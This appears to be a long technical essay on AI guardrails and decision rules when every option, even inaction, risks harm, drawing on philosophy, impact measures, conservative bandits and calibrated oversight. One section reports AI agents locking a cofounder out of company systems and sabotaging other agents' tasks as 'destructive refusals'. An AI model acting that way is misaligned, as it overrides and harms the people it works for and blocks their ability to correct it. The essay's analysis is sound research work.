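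LawZero, the Montreal organisation where Bengio and several co-authors work, hopes to use Scientist AI to monitor the most advanced AI systems. Its immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. In a statement on the 2026 paper, LawZero says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the predictor, but the agent it guards can still become less useful. If the predictor correctly estimates a 1% chance of irreversible damage and the limit is 0.1%, the guardrail will block the action, even though it would cause no such damage 99 times out of 100.

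## Whether doing nothing is a safe default

When a guardrail blocks an action, most designs fall back on a baseline action. Some, including calibrated oversight, assume that a harmless one is always available. If this assumption holds, the permissible set is never empty, though the agent still has to know which action is harmless and be able to carry it out. It failed in the earlier server example, where even doing nothing exceeded the limit.

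### Three systems that cannot simply stop

A self-driving car is usually safe when it stops in a parking bay. If it stops in a motorway lane just past a bend, a driver coming round at 30 m/s may first see it from 80 m away. A driver who takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 m to stop, so the moving car hits the stationary one at about 17 m/s (62 km/h).

Pulling over is the usual alternative to stopping in place, but it can also go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 6 m. Pulling over makes sense after most minor collisions, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

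Stopping an insulin pump becomes more dangerous the longer it stays off. If the user's blood sugar falls too low, pausing the pump is the right response, and some pumps do this automatically. But a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for several hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Medtronic's early automatic pumps therefore resumed delivery after two hours if the user did not respond.

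A bank transfer takes money out of one account and adds it to another. If the software stops between these steps, the money is missing. Databases avoid this by treating the two steps as a single transaction, which they either complete or undo after a crash.

This becomes harder when the accounts are in different databases. In a common procedure called two-phase commit, a coordinating program checks whether each database is ready to make the change, then tells them all to complete it or all to cancel it. Suppose a database reports that it is ready and then loses contact with the coordinator. It can't safely complete or cancel the change, because the other databases may have done the opposite. It has to wait, and meanwhile it keeps the affected records locked, so other programs can't use them.

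"Doing nothing" can mean several different things. Inaction means sending no new commands, so whatever is already under way continues. Stopping means ending a process, which is itself an action and may take time. Undoing means restoring an earlier state, often through several steps that each need a safety check. Refusing means declining a request, which leaves the person who made it free to try something else.

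| System | Inaction | Stopping | Undoing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30 m/s | Leaves its lane at the next bend | May leave an obstacle on the road | Impossible after a crash | Safe before the trip starts |
| Insulin pump | Keeps delivering at the last rate | Safe for a limited time | Impossible, though sugar can counteract a dose | User can still inject by hand |
| Transfer between its two steps | Money stays missing | Money stays missing | Restores the balance if nobody has relied on the change | Safe before the first step |

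Refusing is usually safest before the agent has started a task. Refusing halfway through has the same effects as stopping.

### When precaution forbids every option

Governments face the same problem when they regulate new technologies. Many environmental and health policies rely on some version of the precautionary principle. In its mild form, the principle says only that regulators need not wait for scientific certainty before they act against a serious threat. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form defeats itself:

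1. A strong precautionary principle forbids any course that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is weak.
2. Allowing a new drug or technology might cause serious harm.
3. Restricting it might also cause serious harm, for example by keeping a treatment from patients or pushing people towards a riskier substitute.
4. The principle therefore forbids allowing it, restricting it and every policy in between.

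Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice the dangers of a new drug more readily than the deaths that continue without it, in effect treating the existing situation as harmless.

The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that a principle this strong would be useless, but denies that precaution has to take this form. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Steel says a usable version must specify how serious the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also forbid it. Efficiency favours the less costly of the consistent precautions. A carbon tax would be consistent if science supports a plausible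 path from emissions to catastrophe but none from the tax to catastrophe.

This answers Sunstein where the evidence distinguishes between the options, but it doesn't guarantee that a good option will pass. For example, a rule might forbid the server agent any action with at least a 1% chance of a loss above 80. The intruder world has a probability of 1%, so the rule forbids all three actions and fails the consistency test. Raising the probability threshold to 2% permits all three actions. Raising the loss threshold to 91 instead permits only doing nothing, which passes the test but is by far the worst choice in the other two worlds. Efficiency can't help, because it only compares options that have already passed.

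Steel's evidence condition concerns scientific plausibility and doesn't require a numerical probability. Someone still has to decide what counts as plausible, just as someone has to choose a pessimism level.

### The paralysis argument

A prohibition on every possible harm is an extreme rule, but MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, reach a similar result from the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

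Some proposals for AI safety include the same asymmetry. Bajgar and Horenovsky want AI systems to respect negative rights, which protect people from interference, but they do not require every system to help fulfil positive rights, which entitle people to things such as education. A robot that watched someone drown without helping would violate no negative right.

The paralysis argument has five premises:

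1. Almost everything a person does has vast, unforeseeable effects.
2. As far as anyone can tell, these effects contain as much benefit as harm, and keeping still would not improve the balance.
3. A person who acts causes the resulting harm, whereas a person who keeps still only allows harm. The reasons against causing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm or in favour of providing an equal benefit.
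4. The reasons to bring about a benefit are no stronger than the reasons to let the same benefit happen.
5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible.

The first premise relies on how easily small events change who is born. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. The resulting child will affect other people for a lifetime, perhaps by causing a fatal accident or preventing one. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action that alters the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives has probably changed a conception. A single drive may not do that, but their argument requires only a significant risk that it does.

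To support the fourth premise, they describe a person with one vial of medicine who can use it to save one patient or let someone else use it to save five. If saving people oneself carried as much extra moral weight as killing them oneself does, it might be right to save the one. They think it is clearly right to let the other person save the five.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Suppose the unforeseeable effects include N deaths and N rescues whether a person drives or stays at home. Count a death that the person causes as k times as bad as one that the person allows, and let b be the foreseeable benefit of the trip. Driving then scores

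b + N − kN = b − (k − 1)N,

while staying at home scores N − N = 0. If k is only 1.1 and N is 1,000, the trip has to produce a foreseeable benefit worth more than 100 lives.

MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that people should sit still until they starve. They use this absurdity to argue that ordinary moral views need to change.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

The philosopher James Lenman holds that people may normally ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no single probability threshold separates foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones. Suppose a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If it instead has the same chance of killing a million people, anyone about to press it should reconsider. This argument succeeds against a fixed threshold, but designers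 could still exclude remote effects for another reason, such as a lack of evidence about which action would make those effects worse.

Another reply is that the driver isn't responsible for any later deaths because other people's free choices intervene. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to a dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator. The dealer acts wrongly even though others do the killing, and even if a competitor would have made the sale. But the dealer knows what the weapons are for, whereas the driver has no idea who might die or how. The example shows that people can be responsible for harm that results from someone else's choice, but not that they always are.

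A more promising defence is that the trip is fair to everybody in advance, because nobody can expect to be worse off for it and the driver expects to benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an ambulance whose AI system will run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in the community could have better odds of survival with the ambulance, yet MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be impermissible to use it. Readers who would accept the ambulance have no reason to give up this defence.

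The most important objection for machines is that keeping still can cause harm. In one case from the paper, an earthquake throws a person on top of someone else, who will suffocate unless the person moves. Staying put seems much closer to killing than to letting die. MacAskill and Mogensen regard the case as unusual and admit that they are "not totally confident" that their argument supports immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it supports something nearly as unattractive, perhaps a life without plans or intentions.

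Such cases are more common for machines that work in several steps. An agent that takes money from one account and then stops bears some responsibility for the missing money, because its first step created the danger and its inaction lets the harm continue. A rule that counts only new commands as actions would not account for this.

MacAskill and Mogensen respond to this problem by denying that every action leaves long-run benefit and harm evenly balanced. If some actions can be expected to improve the distant future, a person may have strong enough reason to take them. But this implies a very demanding duty to take such actions, which conflicts with the common belief that morality leaves people mostly free to pursue their own projects.

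### Whether some action must be permissible

All these arguments describe an agent with no permissible action as absurd. Some philosophers go further and say that correct moral rules could never produce such a situation, because people can't have a duty to do the impossible. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it.
2. If an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, the agent ought to do both.
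3. In a moral dilemma, an agent ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both.

The last two premises imply that the agent ought to do both. The first premise then implies that the agent can do both, which contradicts the third. Anyone who accepts the first two premises must conclude that there are no moral dilemmas.

An empty permissible set leads to the same contradiction. If patching, restarting and doing nothing are all wrong, the server agent ought to avoid each of them. The second premise then implies that it ought to avoid all three, which is impossible.

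Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), accepted that "ought implies can" but denied that a duty to do each of two things implies a duty to do both. Someone who has promised to attend two weddings at the same hour may have a duty to attend each without having a duty to attend both. Peter Vallentyne, in *Two Types of Moral Dilemmas* (1989), distinguished dilemmas in which duties conflict from those in which every available action is forbidden, and argued that the concept of duty does not rule out the second kind.

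Ruth Barcan Marcus offered a more practical view in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She described a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a black two meets a red ace, but they are still consistent, because that pairing might never come up. Marcus argued that moral rules can conflict in the same way, and that people should arrange their lives to make such conflicts rarer.

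For an engineer, an empty permissible set is a possible result of a calculation. "Ought implies can" still matters when deciding how to treat what the agent does next. If no action is permissible, it makes little sense to blame the agent for choosing the least harmful one. But relabelling that action as permissible would hide that the agent broke a limit. Recording it as a violation prompts the designers to look for the earlier decision that left the agent without a safe option, an approach Marcus's view supports.

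### How impact measures choose a baseline

Some researchers build the comparison with inaction into the agent's goal. A robot told to fetch a cup may knock over a vase on the way if its instructions don't mention vases. An impact measure discourages this by penalizing changes to the world, and designers have to choose the baseline for measuring those changes.

Krakovna and colleagues compare several baselines for measuring an agent's side effects in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent every change, including those people want. It might take a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt could collect the reward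 and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

Attainable Utility Preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent has a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and the penalty depends on how much an action changes its ability to achieve them. One version of the agent's reward is

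R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, Q_i is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i afterwards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring more power than it needs.

Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so a large enough λ makes the agent idle. Suppose the server agent has one auxiliary goal, and it could score 0.8 on that goal after doing nothing but 0.6 after installing a patch. The penalty for patching, before multiplying by λ, is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If patching gives a reward of 1 and doing nothing gives 0, the agent installs the patch as long as λ is below 4.

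Now suppose an intruder is about to wreck the server. The agent could achieve only 0.1 after doing nothing, but 0.9 after disconnecting the intruder. The penalty is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so for the same reward of 1 the agent acts only if λ is below 0.125. The formula penalises preventing damage more heavily when the damage would be worse, so an agent with λ = 1 would install routine patches but let the intruder destroy the server.

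A larger reward for stopping intruders would fix this case, but the designers would have to foresee the case. They could also choose a more suitable baseline. For a car on a bend, that might be following the lane instead of sending no steering commands. But they would then need to know a safe default for each situation, which they had hoped the impact measure would make unnecessary.

When doing nothing is harmless, the penalty need not make an agent useless. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds based on the Game of Life, and found that agents could complete their tasks with fewer side effects.

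### Refusals that act on the world

A language model that declines a request usually just writes a message, but an agent with access to a computer can do much more. In November 2026, a group of AI agents locked a startup's cofounder, known as Davidad, out of the company's system. The lockout lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026). In *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* (2026), the other cofounder, who writes as simeon_c, compared the agents' behaviour to the computer's refusal to obey an astronaut in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

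simeon_c blames safeguards against misuse. The hypothesis is that training models to resist persistent and sophisticated attempts to obtain forbidden help makes them "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject, including legitimate work on computer security. They may then turn against the user.

This is only a hypothesis so far, because a single incident can't show whether the safeguards caused the behaviour or whether, for example, the agents misjudged what the user had authorised. simeon_c proposes testing it with prompts that range from closely related to cybersecurity to clearly unrelated, and predicts that hostile behaviour will rise steeply near the forbidden subjects. Another experiment would compare models with different amounts of safety training, each with and without separate content filters. This could show whether the filters alone have a similar effect, which simeon_c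 suspects with less confidence.

simeon_c's best guess is that developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards but keep filters against biological misuse. simeon_c concedes that this would give unskilled attackers more access to hacking tools, but expects it to help defenders too. That is a large policy change to base on one incident and an untested explanation.

hadad makes a narrower case that does not depend on what caused the lockout. Refusals are necessary, but an agent should not sabotage the person it works for. hadad calls refusals that do so "destructive" and gives two other examples. An agent may write notes into its memory files to stop other copies from finishing a task. A safeguard may also react to an attacker's hidden instructions by switching to a weaker model, which is easier to attack.

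The most persuasive argument against lockouts concerns security. If an agent will lock out users who appear to be doing something terrible, an attacker can plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. The user may then be unable to convince the agent otherwise, because developers train models to resist persuasive excuses. hadad imagines a false alarm during maintenance that leaves a hospital without its medical records. Determined criminals can also run their agents in isolated environments, where a lockout does little damage.

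hadad would therefore have the agent stop and tell the user why, leaving any decision to ban an account or contact the authorities to the company that provides the AI. An exception might be justified in "very extreme cases".

Stopping is a good default when it is safe, but an agent may become suspicious halfway through a database change, when stopping at once could do as much damage as a lockout. It would be safer to bring the database to a working state, if the agent can do so without giving the help it objects to, and then tell the user which steps remain. The agent should leave the user's access unchanged so that someone can still correct it if its suspicion is wrong.

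## Judging actions by comparison instead of by their worst outcome

An agent still has to choose when every option, including stopping, could end badly. Maximin is the simplest rule for choosing without probabilities. The agent finds each action's worst possible outcome, then takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under this rule, the server agent does nothing, which saves a few points in the intruder world but scores 50 points lower than patching does in the ordinary world.

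### Harsanyi's objection to maximin

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that nobody could live by maximin, the rule of judging each action by its worst possible outcome. He describes a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin favours the New York job, however unlikely a crash may be. For the same reason, the New Yorker could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

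Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. Rawls argued that they would protect themselves against ending up at the bottom, as maximin requires. But Rawls did not propose maximin for everyday life. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999), a revised edition of the book Harsanyi was reviewing, calls the rule "not, in general, a suitable guide" and names three conditions that make it plausible:

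1. The person choosing has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The person cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* adds that Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role. It also stresses that people choose their society's principles once and cannot renegotiate them. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where maximising expected utility would do about as well. Maximising expected utility is less useful to engineers who have no probabilities they trust.

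The server agent meets neither the second condition nor the third. Maximin guarantees only that it loses no more than 90, which is hardly a satisfactory minimum, and the other actions are at most five points worse in the worst case. A spacecraft is a better candidate for maximin if it can wait safely for Earth to reply and a wrong move could destroy it.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret still looks for the worst case, but it uses regret in place of loss. The agent chooses

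argmin over a, max over w in W, of [ L(a, w) − min over b of L(b, w) ].

| Action | Regret in ordinary world | Regret in faulty-software world | Regret in intruder world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Restart | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

The agent now installs the patch. The intruder does 90 points of damage whichever action the agent takes, so those points cancel out. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) illustrates this in *Foundations of Statistics* with a guessing game in which the player pays a tax or receives a bonus that no guess can affect. He points out that this money makes no difference to the player's regret.

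Savage thought that a rule based on outcomes alone was untenable because it could make evidence worthless. In one example, a person suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it is a loss of 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury, counted as a loss of 10, if it is not. Maximin favours replacing the ladder.

Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and only one in ten defective ones. If the ladder is defective, relying on the test loses 1.9 on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from replacing it, so replacement is still the maximin choice. The largest regret from relying on the test is 0.9, compared with 2 for always replacing the ladder and 9 for always using it, so relying on the test is the minimax regret choice.

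Minimizing the largest possible regret would still keep the New Yorker from taking the job in Chicago. If the plane crashed, the New Yorker would die, and choosing the other job would have prevented that death, so Chicago has by far the larger possible regret. The comparison removes only losses that no available action can prevent, so an unlikely catastrophe that the agent could avoid still determines the decision.

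Savage did not defend the rule for every case. If someone following it were offered an even-money bet that ordinary car engines would be obsolete by 1970, they would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, even though betting against obsolescence looked like a sound investment. Savage found the rule acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what other serious options risk. The server agent meets this condition because its regret for patching is at most 5.

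### How an unused option can change the choice

Savage also discusses the statistician Herman Chernoff's objection that adding an option can change which of the old options has the lowest maximum regret, even if nobody chooses the new one. This is like a customer who was about to buy chicken switching to duck after hearing that the butcher also has goose.

Suppose the server agent can also disconnect the machine, with a loss of 60 in the ordinary and faulty-software worlds and 70 in the intruder world. The agent can now avoid some of the intruder's damage, so the actions that don't avoid it have higher regret.

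| Action | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5 | 25 |
| Restart | 20 | 22 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Disconnect | not available | 60 |

The agent now restarts the server instead of patching it, even though the results of each action have not changed and the agent does not intend to disconnect anything.

The effect is worse if designers turn regret into a limit. With a limit of 10, patching was permissible, but no action is permissible once disconnecting becomes possible. This can't happen under a limit on losses, where a new action can only add to the permissible set.

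Savage answers that nobody claims the rule finds the best action; it is a rule of thumb for cases where probabilities are too vague to use. He adds that a banquet committee might naturally compromise by switching from chicken to duck once goose is on offer. This defense is less reassuring for a guardrail, because a developer could change which actions the guardrail approves by installing a tool the agent never uses.

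### Keeping a share of a baseline's reward

Designers can avoid this problem by comparing every action with one baseline that stays the same when new options appear. Conservative bandits are an example. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it does not know. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) study a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times.

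*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a common form of the constraint:

Σ r(a_i) ≥ (1 − α) t r(a_b) for every t > 0.

The left side is the total reward over the first t rounds, r(a_b) is the baseline's reward per round, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent takes it only if its past rewards plus the estimated reward of the new action would keep the total above the floor. Otherwise the agent takes the baseline action, which builds up a surplus for later experiments.

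Suppose the baseline earns 10 per round, α is 0.1, and a new action might earn nothing. After n baseline rounds, the agent can try the action once if 10n ≥ 9(n + 1), so it has to wait nine rounds. With α = 0.01, it has to wait 99.

These algorithms guarantee a minimum for the running total, usually with high probability, but not for any single round. In tests reported in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), algorithms that had to meet the constraint at every step never broke it, but they performed somewhat worse as a result. A version that had to meet it only at certain checkpoints fell below the minimum between them.

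A stricter version applies the limit to the expected reward in every round, so the agent can't use good rounds to offset a bad one. Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, have the agent list the actions that meet the limit under every plausible estimate of the rewards. If the list is empty, the agent takes the baseline action with a small random change. The change lets the agent keep learning and is small enough that even its worst effect stays within the limit.

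This works only if the agent can vary its actions by degrees, which it can't do when deciding whether to install a patch. The baseline's reward must also be known and positive. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) makes the same assumption. If the baseline earned −10, a 10% allowance would put the floor at −9, and the baseline itself would fall below it.

An agent can sometimes keep such a promise while knowing nothing about the rewards. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) considers a policy that chooses three options 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. A new policy must get at least 80% as much reward, whatever the options are worth. Since any one option might be the only one with a reward, the new policy must choose each at least 80% as often as before. That leaves 20% of its choices free for experiments. If these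 go to the least-used options first, the new policy chooses every option at least 26% of the time. The common practice of mixing in uniformly random choices can raise that minimum to only 20.5% while meeting the same requirement.

### Beating the baseline in every plausible world

A hospital or company may want to improve its current policy using past records, without live experiments. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, choose the policy that solves

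max over π, min over ξ in Ξ, of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ].

Here ρ is a policy's total return (with later rewards counting for less), π_B is the baseline policy, and Ξ is the set of models that are plausible given the records. The baseline scores zero against itself, so the best policy can't score less than zero. If the true model is in Ξ, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The subtraction compares both policies in the same world, unlike a more common test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return is at least as high as the baseline's best. In one of the paper's examples, the new policy earns 11 in one world and −9 in the other, while the baseline earns 10 and −10. The common test rejects the new policy because −9 is less than 10, although the new policy is better by 1 in both worlds. It would also reject the baseline compared with itself, because −10 is less than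 10.

Petrik and colleagues prove that their problem is NP-hard. Their practical approximation assumes the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, which is reasonable if the records contain many examples of those actions. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximate method did much better than the alternatives when data was scarce. It kept to the baseline in states where the model was unreliable and improved on it elsewhere.

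An agent required never to do worse than its baseline can still end up idle. If the server agent's baseline is doing nothing, it keeps doing nothing, because in the intruder world patching is five points worse and restarting is two points worse. If its baseline is restarting, it keeps restarting, because patching is three points worse in the intruder world.

A tolerance of five points would allow the patch in either case, but a tolerance set as a share of the baseline's reward might not. If reward is 100 minus the loss, then in the intruder world patching earns 5 and doing nothing earns 10. The tolerance would have to let the agent give up half the baseline's reward, even though patching loses at most five points more than doing nothing.

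*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a similar idea, relative pessimism, for agents that learn only from recorded data. The method trains a policy against a second model, the critic, which estimates how good the policy's actions are. The critic has to fit the data approximately, but its training also favours estimates that rate the learned policy poorly compared with the policy that produced the data. A setting controls the balance between these two aims.

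A learner that copies the recorded policy scores zero under any critic, so pessimism alone doesn't push it to do worse. The learned policy is meant to be guaranteed at least as good as the recorded one, but this depends on having enough data and a critic that can closely represent the true values.

### When a good comparison hides a bad result

None of these guarantees makes a bad baseline safe. In the example from Petrik and colleagues, a return of −9 is acceptable because the baseline would earn −10. If the current policy destroys a customer's only backup once in every thousand jobs, a new policy could do so just as often and still meet the guarantee.

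A limit on the running total can still allow a single large loss. After 1,000 rounds with a reward of 10 each, and with α = 0.1, the conservative bandit formula would allow one action that loses 991. Researchers often exclude this by limiting how low rewards can go. Afsharrad and colleagues, for example, assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. Designers can't make that assumption about an agent that can do irreversible damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* also warns that when an agent's actions affect later states, going back to the baseline may not restore the total quickly.

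An option with small regret can also be catastrophic. Rawls gives an example in which one option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. With n = 1,000, maximin selects the second option, a choice Rawls agrees is irrational once n is large enough. Minimax regret selects the first, whose largest regret is only 0.001. But that regret would mean death for someone who needs the 1/n to survive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that caution would be rational for such a person.

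The five-point difference between patching and doing nothing could likewise represent losing the last usable copy of the data. Designers could assign that outcome a much larger loss, but the agent would then avoid it however unlikely it was, just as the New Yorker avoids the flight.

A system can compare regrets to choose an action and use a limit on losses to decide when to warn its operators. When no action keeps the server agent's loss below 50, it could install the patch, because that option has the lowest maximum regret, and warn its operators that it can no longer stay within the limit. If they find that the intruder threatens the last backup, they can stop the patch or give the agent another option.

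## Accepting a set rate of failures

Each of the server agent's actions keeps the loss within the limit of 50 unless there is an intruder, so none of them is certain to meet the limit. Designers who think an intruder is unlikely can keep the limit and accept that the agent will sometimes exceed it. They then have to decide how often is acceptable and find a way to hold the agent to that rate.

### Chance constraints

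A chance constraint requires an action to meet the limit with a stated probability instead of in every world. If α is the accepted probability of failure, the permissible set becomes

P = { a : Pr[ L(a, w) ≤ c ] ≥ 1 − α }.

*Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes chance constraints as permitting "constraint violations up to specified probability limits". *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) presents them as a compromise for problems where satisfying the constraint in every case would cost too much or be impossible.

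Suppose again that the ordinary world has a probability of 90%, the faulty-software world 9% and the intruder world 1%. All three of the server agent's actions are permissible if α is at least 1%, and none are if it is lower.

This rule counts failures but ignores their size, so a loss of 51 matters as much as a loss of 95. A stricter alternative, conditional value at risk, limits the average loss in the worst α of cases. With α = 5%, those cases are the intruder world and four percentage points of the faulty-software world. The average loss from patching is then

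(0.01 × 95 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 27.

The same calculation gives 42.4 for restarting and 58 for doing nothing. A limit of 50 on this average allows the agent to patch or restart but rules out doing nothing, the action that maximin selects. With α = 2%, the averages are 52.5, 61 and 70, so the permissible set is empty again, even though all three actions still satisfy the ordinary chance constraint.

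Both rules need probabilities, and checking a chance constraint by simulation takes many samples when α is small, because failures are then rare. One general method draws random cases and looks for a decision that satisfies the constraint in all of them. For a problem with 200 decision variables and α = 1%, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that this method needs 285,063 cases to give 99% confidence that the decision meets the chance constraint. Designers who know only that the true probability distribution lies in some set can require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in the set, but this reintroduces a worst-case assumption, this time about distributions.

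Control engineers use chance constraints to make model predictive controllers less cautious. *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015) points out that a controller can still have no acceptable plan, because the probability of a violation changes from one step to the next.

In *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020), Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues also object that a safety-critical system should make violations as unlikely as possible, not just keep them below a limit. Their controller first finds the lowest achievable probability of a violation, then pursues its other goals without raising that probability. It always has an action available. But if only one plan has the lowest probability, the controller must follow that plan, however little it achieves.

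### The price of robustness

In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) assume that each uncertain quantity can deviate from its estimate by up to a known amount, and they let designers choose a budget, Γ, for how many may deviate fully at once. A budget of zero ignores uncertainty, while a budget equal to the number of uncertain quantities restores the full worst case. Mannor and colleagues later used a limit on deviations based on the same idea for robust Markov decision processes.

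In one of their examples, a planner chooses from 200 items to get the most valuable load under a weight limit. Each item may weigh up to 10% more or less than its estimate.

| Budget Γ | Value of the load | Reduction in value | Chance of exceeding the weight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | about 50% |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | at most 0.57% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | zero |

The planner therefore gives up 1.5% of the value to remove almost all of the risk, and would have to give up another 4% to remove the rest.

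This works because independent errors mostly cancel out. For n uncertain quantities whose errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a budget of about 1 + 2.33√n keeps the chance of a violation below roughly 1%. The planner then has to allow for about 24 of 100 quantities taking their worst values at once, but only about 105 of 2,000. With five quantities, the formula gives more than five, so the planner has to assume the worst for all of them, just as it would without a budget.

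The saving also disappears if the errors have a common cause. If somebody weighed all 200 items on the same faulty scale, all of them could be 10% heavier than recorded, and a plan with a budget of 36.8 would exceed the limit. The server agent has the same problem, because a single intruder can make every action fail.

### Adjusting caution after each failure

Designers without reliable probabilities can have the agent respond to the failures it observes. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, give the agent one adjustable setting, λ, for how cautious it is. After each decision the agent observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1. In the version where a larger λ means more caution, it then applies the update

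λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless decisions to offset one failure, so λ stays level over time only if one decision in 20 fails.

The resulting guarantee requires no probabilities and holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence of events. However, there must be a level of caution that brings the average loss down to the target within a fixed number of steps, a condition that Lekeufack and colleagues call "eventually safe". A system that only makes predictions can always meet this condition by predicting that anything might happen. A robot doesn't have that option, and Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist.

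A test of the method used a simulated robot that had to cross a busy scene of pedestrians filmed by a drone. A planner with a fixed, very cautious setting never reached the other side. One that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit somebody. A third planner avoided the regions where people might walk and adjusted the size of those regions as it went. It took about 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at every step size used for the adjustments. Sometimes the regions grew until no path was left, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot.

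The planner that adjusted λ crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision at three of four step sizes, but at the smallest it adapted too slowly and hit someone. It was faster than the third planner because a wrong prediction about a distant pedestrian enlarged the third planner's regions but didn't affect λ unless the robot came too close to someone. These results come from a single scene. The target was an average distance of 2 m from the nearest person, and even in the runs without collisions, the robot came within 1.3 m of somebody.

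### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati apply this update to the supervision of AI agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, is for cases where the supervisors are less capable than the agent they supervise. The agent proposes several actions, always including a baseline action a₀, and gives each a utility U(a). A group of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then scores every action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

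Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|,

where q_i(a) is overseer i's score. The system selects the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a) and resolves ties in favour of the baseline. It then observes whether the result was bad and updates λ as before.

The penalty resembles the one in Attainable Utility Preservation, but it can use any kind of score, and λ changes with experience instead of staying fixed. The overseers can disagree about what the agent should do, as long as they score a harmful action differently from the baseline.

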